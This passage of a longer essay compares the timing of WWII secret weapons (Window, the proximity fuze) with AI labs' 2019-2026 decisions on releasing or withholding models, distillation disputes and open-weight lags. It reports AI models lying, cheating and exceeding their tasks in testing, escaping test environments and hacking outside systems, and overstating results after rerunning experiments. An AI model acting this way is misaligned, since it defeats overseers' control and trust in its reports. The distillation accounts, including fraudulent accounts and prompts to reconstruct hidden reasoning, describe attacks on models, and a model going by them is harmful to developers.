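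These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Nobody measured persistence, stealth or stakes before the events, and an early attack fits the model given a suitable estimate of any one of the three. The rare-earth case is more informative because it shows that the model can at least imply that a decision was wrong.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, complain that Axelrod and Iliev define the stakes too vaguely to be useful, because politicians tend to see every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the stakes in the model don't change over time and that it has no explicit term for losses after discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been tapped. Axelrod and Iliev partly anticipate this, saying that the expected gain from Stuxnet should have included the harm of setting a precedent for industrial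 sabotage. They leave a two-sided version of the model to future research.

Paulson and Griffin's own model subtracts a loss in each period after the enemy discovers the weapon. If the gain and loss stay constant, their rule is to use the weapon immediately if the total is positive and never if it is negative. Persistence then has no effect on the choice. Their equation mistakenly applies the chance that the weapon survives the wait only to the gain on the day of use, and not to the gains and losses that follow. Correcting this does not change the rule.

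They also simulated ten periods of randomly rising or falling gains 10,000 times. When the changes were small, the best time to use the weapon was usually the last period, and when they were ten times larger, it was usually near the start. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains can favour early use. This is doubtful, because the simulation picks the best time after the whole sequence is known, which no commander can do. Larger changes also made the gains larger relative to a fixed loss, which by itself would favour using the weapon sooner.

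More recent data cast doubt on one of the numbers in the 2014 paper. Axelrod and Iliev used 312 days, the average length of a zero-day attack, as a guide to stealth. *Racing the Patch*, a study of 60 hacking campaigns between January 2024 and July 2025, found that defenders detected those using zero-days after 42 days. Only about five of the campaigns (8.3 per cent) began with a zero-day, and a flaw detected in one network may still work in others. Using 42 days instead of 312 would have a modest effect on the decision. If the risk of discovery is the same every day, an average of 312 days implies a stealth of about 0.31 over a year, and 42 days implies almost none. With P and w both at 0.9 in the worked example, that raises the threshold only from 0.44 to 0.51.

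### Adding the enemy's copy

None of these papers contains the extension that follows. Paulson and Griffin include a loss after discovery, but it does not depend on how long the enemy takes to make a copy or whether he would have used his own version anyway. Both factors were central to the arguments about Window and the fuze.

Let g be the owner's gain from each month of use and h his loss from each month in which the enemy uses a copy. The copying lag is c months, and the war has m months left. Let q be the chance that the enemy would have used his own version even if the owner had held back. The net gain from starting now, compared with never using the device, is

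net gain = g × m − (1 − q) × h × (m − c)

If the war will end before a copy appears, the second term is zero and the owner should use the device at once. If the war will last much longer than the copying lag, the answer depends mainly on whether g is larger than (1 − q)h.

When the copy would do more harm each month than the device does good, the best time to start is when c months of war remain. Starting a month earlier adds a month of gain but also a month of the larger loss, while starting a month later gives up a month of gain without avoiding any loss. In the invented example near the beginning (20 aircraft saved a month, and 30 lost a month once a copy appeared after six months), if q is zero, starting with six months left gains 120 aircraft, starting with twelve gains 60, and starting with eighteen gains none.

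In the autumn of 1942, Jones's section had discovered that the Germans already understood the foil technique but were afraid to use it first. In the formula, their fear kept q low, but their knowledge meant they might need only weeks to reply.

The discovery shortened the copying lag, which by itself counts slightly against using Window. But the discovery was still a good reason to hurry, because it also lowered Window's persistence, since an enemy who understands foil can develop a defence against it at any time.

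### Window in 1942 and 1943

For Window, g and h can both be counted in lives. The middle estimate is that Window would have cut the loss rate by one percentage point, saving about 22 bombers and 140 airmen a month in late 1942, and about 43 bombers and 280 airmen a month in the spring of 1943. The Blitz killed more than 40,000 people in about eight months, or about 5,000 a month. If p is the chance that using Window would lead to another campaign on that scale, h is 5,000 × p lives a month.

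Germany's copying lag turned out to be one or two weeks, which is negligible in a war with two or three years left. The formula then reduces to comparing g with (1 − q)h. The table gives the value of p at which using Window and withholding it are equally good.

| Period | Airmen saved a month | Break-even p if Germany would not use foil first | Break-even p if there was an even chance that it would |
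|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1942 | 140 | 3% | 6% |
| Spring 1943 | 280 | 6% | 11% |

In late 1942, someone who thought that the German bombers might return from Russia, and that foil would decide whether they could operate over England, could reasonably have put p at 5 per cent and waited. Someone who put it at 1 per cent should have used Window. The formula cannot be used to determine which of them was right, but it shows that they disagreed about the Luftwaffe rather than the value of British bombers.

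By the spring of 1943 the break-even chance had doubled because Bomber Command was flying twice as many sorties. The real chance had fallen, because the few German bombers left in the west could not have repeated the Blitz however much foil they dropped. Even if Window had lowered the loss rate by only 0.3 percentage points, the break-even chance would have been nearly 2 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could have put the real chance that high.

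A smaller campaign was much more likely than another Blitz, and one did take place in early 1944, when German raids killed about 1,500 people. Even if foil caused half of those deaths, which is surely an overestimate, those 750 deaths would be fewer than the number of lives Window would have saved in three months on the middle estimate.

The answer for Window therefore depends mainly on p. Changing the copying lag from two weeks to three months would barely affect it, except during the preparations for Sicily, when the possible harm was concentrated around a single date. With a two-week lag, Bomber Command could have begun using Window around the time of the landings on 10 July without exposing the fleet to German foil in the first days of the invasion. It began two weeks later, and probably lost about 20 bombers because of the delay. But the planners did not know how short the lag would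 be, and a fleet off a hostile coast remains vulnerable for more than a day.

This calculation counts only British lives and leaves out the Germans killed by the bombing that Window made easier. The Germans killed at Hamburg alone far outnumbered the airmen Window saved.

### The fuze in 1943 and 1944

For the fuze, h is about 280 to 840 men a month, based on the earlier estimate of how many RAF bombers a German copy might have brought down.

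Almost any plausible set of numbers supports the restriction in 1943, when the armies had hardly any fuzes and the war would last many more months.

In 1944 the gain grew and less of the war remained. The table shows how many lives a month the fuze would have had to save on land to make up for the bomber crews lost to a German copy. It uses the actual date the war in Europe ended, which nobody knew at the time, and assumes that Germany would not have produced a fuze without copying the Allied one.

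| Release date | Months of war left | Lives a month needed if copying took 6 months | If copying took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1944 | 16 | 175 to 525 | 70 to 210 |
| Early June 1944 | 11 | 130 to 380 | 0 |
| 1 September 1944 | 8 | 70 to 210 | 0 |
| 25 October 1944 | 6½ | 20 to 65 | 0 |

By September the requirement was low, at 210 lives saved a month, even if Germany could copy the fuze in six months, which would have been very fast. The Americans had more than 4,000 known dead in the first eighteen days of the Ardennes battle, or about 230 a day. At that rate, the fuze would have had to prevent only about one death in thirty to meet the requirement. Fewer soldiers died in most other months, and nobody knows how many Allied lives the fuze could have saved, but a gain of this size seems plausible once the armies had plenty of shells.

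These figures probably understate the danger, because they come from RAF operations in 1943. If the monthly loss had been three times as large, the armies would have needed to save up to 630 lives a month to justify release in September on the six-month assumption, and the case for waiting would have looked reasonable. A jammer in the bombers that stopped half of the extra losses would have halved the number of lives the armies needed to save.

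For the fuze, the copying lag and the length of the war matter most. A planner in September who expected victory by Christmas should have released it immediately. One who expected the war to last until the end of 1945 had more reason to wait, because if Germany took six months to copy the fuze, ten months of fighting would remain. The Combined Chiefs had estimates of how fast Germany could copy it, so they were at least considering the lag.

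### Showing a weapon to deter

The models above assume that a secret is valuable only when its owner uses it, but a weapon can also be useful because an opponent knows about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, begin with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country. The machine cannot deter an attack because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it.

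The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long developed the argument for long peacetime competitions in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). They argue that revealing weapons that depend on secrecy can bring political advantages, whereas much earlier scholarship held that states had little reason to reveal them. States are more likely to reveal such a capability when they can duplicate it, presumably because they can then replace what they give away, and when it is doubtful that the adversary can counter it. The article's main case is the American ability to hunt Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War.

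James Holmes (2020), who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College, agrees with much of this in *Article Review 145* but thinks there are options between showing a weapon and hiding it. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical details of its missile secret. Holmes adds that weapons kept completely secret often perform badly because nobody has practised with them. Both wartime cases support him, since secrecy left the RAF unready to drop Window and the American artillery unready to fire the fuze.

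Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* suggests that revealing part of a capability may also mislead a rival into spending money on defending against something it only partly understands. McRae had a similar idea when he proposed dropping an American radio receiver on Japan. But showing a weapon to one rival can help others acquire the technology. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate this risk in *Correspondence*, in discussing Green and Long's article.

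Deterrence was of little use with Window. In 1942 Britain could have let Germany know that it had foil and would use it if Germany did, but Göring already feared that. By 1943 Britain was doing most of the bombing and had nothing to gain from neither side using foil.

Publicity might have worked better for the fuze. Some enemy pilots might have been more cautious if they had known that American ships had shells that could sense an aircraft, but an announcement would also have told German engineers that such a fuze was possible. The United States and Germany were already at war, so there was much less to deter than in the peacetime rivalry that Green and Long describe.

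### Who bears the cost of waiting

The formula adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same people. In the argument over Window, Bomber Command's crews were dying without the foil, while Fighter Command, Anti-Aircraft Command and the civilians they defended would suffer if Germany used it in return. Releasing the fuze would help the armies on the ground but endanger bomber crews if Germany copied it. A service that considers only its own losses will oppose release, however much another service would gain.

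This gives the fearful service an advantage if everyone affected has to agree. Suppose releasing a device would save one service 40 aircraft a month but make another lose ten. Together they would save 30, but the second would still refuse unless someone above them overruled it or offered it something in return.

The service that fears retaliation also tends to be the authority on how bad it would be. Douglas knew better than Harris how his night fighters would cope with foil, so Bomber Command could not easily dispute his warning. Losses from withholding Window were also harder to trace to a decision than losses from retaliation would have been. Nobody could name the crews whom Window would have saved on a given night, and German guns and fighters would get the blame for their deaths. If German bombers had burned an English city while dropping foil, everyone would have blamed the decision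 to use Window.

Treating every objection as self-interest would be unfair. Morrison was speaking for civilians, who needed a representative and had no other at the July 1943 meeting. Leigh-Mallory, unlike Douglas before him, had accepted the risk to his own command.

Churchill was responsible for the bombers, the fighters and the civilians, so he could weigh one loss against another, as he did in July 1943. No one person could make that decision for the fuze, because its release needed agreement among the British and American chiefs. Arnold, whose bombers a German copy would have threatened, was one of those chiefs. Lear's gunners wanted the shells, but because he was not a chief, he had to rely on General George Marshall, who headed the whole US Army and was responsible for both Arnold's airmen and Lear's soldiers.

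## 2019 to 2026: what an AI release reveals and how fast rivals catch up

The copying lag also matters to companies that build large AI models, which have to decide when to use something that rivals may copy. Their main products are language models, programs that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

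### Four things a rival can learn

At a minimum, a release shows rivals that a capability is possible. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning, but every competitor learned from the announcement that this kind of training worked.

A rival may also learn the method. In February 2019 OpenAI described how it had built its GPT-2 model but withheld the largest version. That August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, built using about $50,000 worth of computing.

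Once people can use a model, a rival can train another model on its outputs, a practice called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses for less than $500. They used the examples to turn a small model from Meta into an assistant called Alpaca. The researchers announced what they had done, so nobody disputes this case.

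Finally, a rival may get the weights. Meta offered the weights of that small model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them on an internet forum about a week after the February 2023 announcement. Other developers publish weights by choice. Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

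Releasing a model's weights gives away much more than a dud shell did, because anyone can copy a file without a factory. The other three leave a rival with more work. A rival that has only the outputs needs its own model to train on them, and one that has only the news must also find a method.

### What DeepSeek could have learned from o1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1 appeared. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard American school mathematics exam, and o1 scored 79.2 per cent. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper explaining the training, but not the training data. The licence for the weights allowed others to distil the model.

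The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The model answers the same question several times and a program checks the answers. Each attempt then gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards the right kind without anyone having to show it how to reason. In a trial version called R1-Zero, this training alone raised the exam score from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

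R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with several thousand worked examples. It later trained the model on about 800,000 selected ones.

OpenAI had revealed some of this when it announced o1. It said it had used reinforcement learning, showed that accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think, and printed a few examples of the reasoning in full. Ordinary users saw only summaries of the reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason.

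DeepSeek could therefore have learned from o1 that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training to use. It had already published the scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1. Its R1 paper reports two failed attempts, one at searching through possible lines of reasoning and the other at grading each step. This suggests that the team had at most an outline of OpenAI's method.

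The dispute is over whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 appeared, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony for a congressional hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's paper described using external data. The paper says that some of the worked examples came from prompting models, but it doesn't name them.

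In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek responded that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Distillation is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's improvement, because that stage of training used only the model's own attempts and a check on the answers. But a model already trained on many AI-written solutions may have been easier to improve. Within a week of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley reproduced the effect on a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. They started from another company's model, so their result shows that the published method works but not how much DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's work.

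### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. The News quotes the company as saying it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

Eleven days later, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

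Anthropic reports that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. If Anthropic is right, hiding a model's reasoning protects it less than OpenAI may have hoped in 2024, because a rival can ask the model to reconstruct it. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A rival can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost at once, though it still has to train and release its own model.

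The accusations grew through the year. On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives Anthropic's later counts, which are easier to compare as daily averages because they cover periods of different lengths.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
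|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to generate the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

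China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the US agencies on 9 September. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing had made the same point in July, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports.

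On-record responses from the accused companies are harder to find. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond to the *Global Times* before publication. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers defended Moonshot in July, saying they saw no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

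In its second argument, the ministry defends distillation without denying that it took place. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, for MiniMax, a match with the company's public product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for American export controls on chips.

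Even if the counts are all accurate, they don't measure how much the Chinese models gained. Alpaca learned to follow instructions from only 52,000 examples, so millions of exchanges could clearly matter. But measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the Claude material, which only the accused companies could do.

American developers have looked for countermeasures to distillation. In October Anthropic said that, in early results, its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that holds up, distillation may become a much slower way to copy a model that is already on sale.

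### How far behind the open-weight models are

Several groups measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

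The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, gives 52 days. Three reasonable starting points give gaps of 52, 64 and 93 days for the same pair of models.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimated it at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

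| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

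The general estimate for May comes from Epoch AI, and the furniture result from its *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own figure in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and says the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be training their models towards the public tests, deliberately or not. Distillation could have a similar effect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a 2026 memo that distilled models could look comparable on selected tests, according to ASIS International. Comparisons over several years are harder still because old tests become too easy, so SemiAnalysis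 had to rescale the scores within each period.

### Why a gap is not a copying lag

The gap between two models is only the time between the dates on which they reached the same score. It differs from a copying lag because neither developer need have learned anything from the other.

Suppose one company releases a model in January and a rival matches it in April. The three-month gap does not show how much the release helped the rival. If the rival would otherwise have taken until June, the release sped it up by two months. If it would have got there in April anyway, withholding the model would not have slowed it.

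The extended timing model separates the copying lag from the chance that the other side would have acted anyway. The measured gap between a release and a rival's equivalent reflects both. A short gap may mean that rivals copy quickly, which is a reason to withhold, or that they were already close behind on their own, which is a reason not to.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks by itself, much as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic had announced its model but restricted access to it, so Z.ai knew that the capability was possible. According to Anthropic, Z.ai was also collecting outputs from Claude that summer. But Z.ai may have learned little from the announcement or the outputs. Fasano and colleagues had already expected many other models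 to acquire this ability as AI improved.

Public release dates can also mislead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which applies to followers as well as leaders. A leading laboratory's closest competitors are also other leading laboratories rather than open-weight developers. In October 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within three points of one another on Epoch's general index, while the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points earlier in the year. A developer worried mainly about another leading laboratory should expect a gap much shorter than three months.

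The GPT-2 case comes closer to showing how long copying takes, because Gokaslan and Cohen set out to reproduce a particular model from a published description. They took at most six months. They had little money, and a large company in a hurry could presumably have done it faster.

### When two laboratories find the same thing

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem is a logic puzzle that asks whether a long list of conditions can all be true at once. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve its hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

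OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, and The New York Times reported it in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic says in its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model could not have learned the result from OpenAI's release, which came ten days later.

If OpenAI had kept its refutation secret, it would have gained very little time over Anthropic. The two companies worked independently but started from much the same published knowledge, as Britain, Germany and Japan had when they discovered foil. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

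A mathematical result may be unusually easy to rediscover, because a computer can check a proof and a model can keep trying until it succeeds. New training methods are harder to judge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent one. Human researchers had published a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and Epoch AI asked two models to devise a method that matched its gains. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

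OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for the slower training its own method caused, apparently by reusing older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results. In a separate trial by Prime Intellect, agents without internet access also failed to produce any fundamentally new method.

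These results suggest that a good training method could stay secret longer than a theorem, but they are weak evidence about competing laboratories, which have human researchers as well as models. Those laboratories also have far more computing power than the allowance of 3,000 processor-hours, which 125 processors can provide in a day.

Epoch's follow-up tests are more informative about copying. Newer models that had evidently memorised the paper still fell short of its results, and so did Fable 5 when testers gave it the text. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Knowing the method helped, but the models also needed skill that the paper did not supply to make it work.

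## 2019 to 2026: AI systems held back, and how far the wartime comparison holds

In public, developers have mostly said they held models back because customers might misuse them or because the models had behaved badly. If the reason were fear of copying, release dates would depend largely on how fast rivals catch up.

### The decisions and the reasons given

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, less than three months after Gokaslan and Cohen had published their own version. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been unnecessary, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be much use for fraud.

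Much more was at stake on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. The model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first. Anthropic warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

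OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch and gives only security concerns as the reason. About 20 companies, each approved by the government, had access from 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July. Earlier in June, an export-control order had forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, although the company disputed the order (Fortune, 2026). Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so that order was closer in form to the wartime bans than any restriction the companies chose themselves.

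In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers in testing and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The nearest wartime equivalent is the safety standard for the proximity fuze, which allowed one burst near the muzzle per million rounds and applied whether or not Germany could copy the fuze.

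In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two delays that some headlines treated as one. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the time was mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

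| What the developer held back | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | Misuse |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | Government request over security, probably misuse |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | The model's own conduct |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced November 2026 | Misuse |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | Theft of the weights, and the model's conduct |

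Only the last row includes a reason similar to the wartime fear of enemy copying, and the thief Anthropic is worried about might not be a competitor. The stated reasons are probably incomplete, since a company gains little by saying it fears its rivals.

Developers' fear of copying shows more clearly in what they publish about their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI could still sell GPT-4 because customers who use a model over the internet don't receive its design. This differs from the wartime case, in which Bomber Command could not drop foil without revealing the design to the Germans.

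### Keeping the weights out of reach

The over-water rule let ships fire the fuze freely because the duds sank. AI developers get similar protection by keeping a model's weights on machines they control. They can then use the model only inside the company, give selected partners access, or sell it to the public as a hosted service.

Anyone who can open an account on a hosted service can collect the model's outputs and use them to train another model, a method called distillation. Restricting access to partners leaves fewer accounts to monitor. But Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, so copies of the weights were presumably in several companies' data centres. Rivals also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. Japanese pilots could likewise see that American shells were bursting close to them,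 so the rule that proximity fuzes be fired only over water protected only the mechanism.

Internal use exposes the least, but employees can take what they know to another company, and thieves can still break in. Unlike a shell, a model may also escape on its own. According to Johnson, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped from internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and some hacked into outside systems.

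After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and required the model to pass an alignment test before employees could use it.

The theft of a model's weights would be worse than the capture of a dud fuze. In the Ardennes the Germans overran thousands of working fuzes but could not have manufactured their own before the war ended. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. Developers also have to guard the weights for as long as the model is worth stealing, whereas a dud on the seabed was out of reach for good.

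The Allies restricted the fuze by where the gun was pointing, whereas AI developers restrict a model by who the customer is and what the customer asks for. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only approved Glasswing customers and vetted security workers can use Mythos 5.1, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. OpenAI gave some approved organisations versions of GPT-5.6 with fewer safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. These arrangements depend on knowing who the customer is, whereas the Allies could rely on the sea to hide duds. Anthropic's reports of thousands of fraudulent accounts suggest that its restrictions are much harder to enforce.

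### What outsiders lose

Restricting a model denies its benefits to everyone without access. When OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6, it said that government approval should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. Restriction can also reduce safety, since a small software company outside Project Glasswing had the same kinds of flaws as the partners but lacked the tool for finding them.

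Anthropic argued that delaying Mythos's wider release would protect such outsiders, because the partners would repair software that everyone uses. WaveSpeed, a vendor's blog and so a weak source, reports that by 22 May software maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them. It says Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for not yet releasing the model.

If the 97 patches took the 45 days since the announcement, maintainers working at that rate would have fixed about 320 flaws, a fifth of the total, in the five months that GLM-5.3 took to catch up with Mythos Preview. The real pace may have been faster, since repairs often start slowly and the maintainers may have dealt with the worst flaws first. Even so, a head start of a few months seems short compared with the repair work it is meant to allow.

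The restriction on Mythos still had a better purpose than much of the delay to Window. A patched flaw is useless to any attacker, whichever model they use, so the danger from a rival's copy falls while the developer waits. The delay to Window gave Britain time to modify its night-fighter radar, but the decline of the German bomber force did more to reduce the danger, and the delay did not contribute to that decline.

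Outsiders also learn less about a model that is held back. Thousands of customers and independent researchers look for faults in a model on sale, but only the company's own staff can do so when it is used only internally. A company can still publish information about such a model, as Anthropic chose to do when it released 244 pages on Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first model card Anthropic had published without making the model commercially available. Amodei has since proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally.

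The history of the fuze shows what can go wrong when only insiders test a device. If Salisbury's recollection is right, a test showed that the fuze could be jammed, Tuve blamed a bad batch, and few people knew enough to disagree.

Anthropic's remedy is to give some outsiders access much like an employee's without publishing what they see. They include METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and two other organisations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are less independent at present, since a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. A few evaluators also cannot try as many things as a large public would, though they would have been well placed to ask Tuve for a second batch.

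### Gains without exposure

An AI model can write code, run experiments and help to train its successor without anyone outside the company knowing that it exists, whereas foil was of no use to Bomber Command while it stayed in a warehouse. The internal Claude model that solved the 3-SAT problem found its algorithm before Anthropic announced anything. In the timing models, the drawback of using a secret is the added risk of losing it. That risk is small for internal use, so a developer has a strong reason to use a withheld model constantly.

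Withholding a model from the public may do little to slow its developer. According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The group estimates that continuing this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

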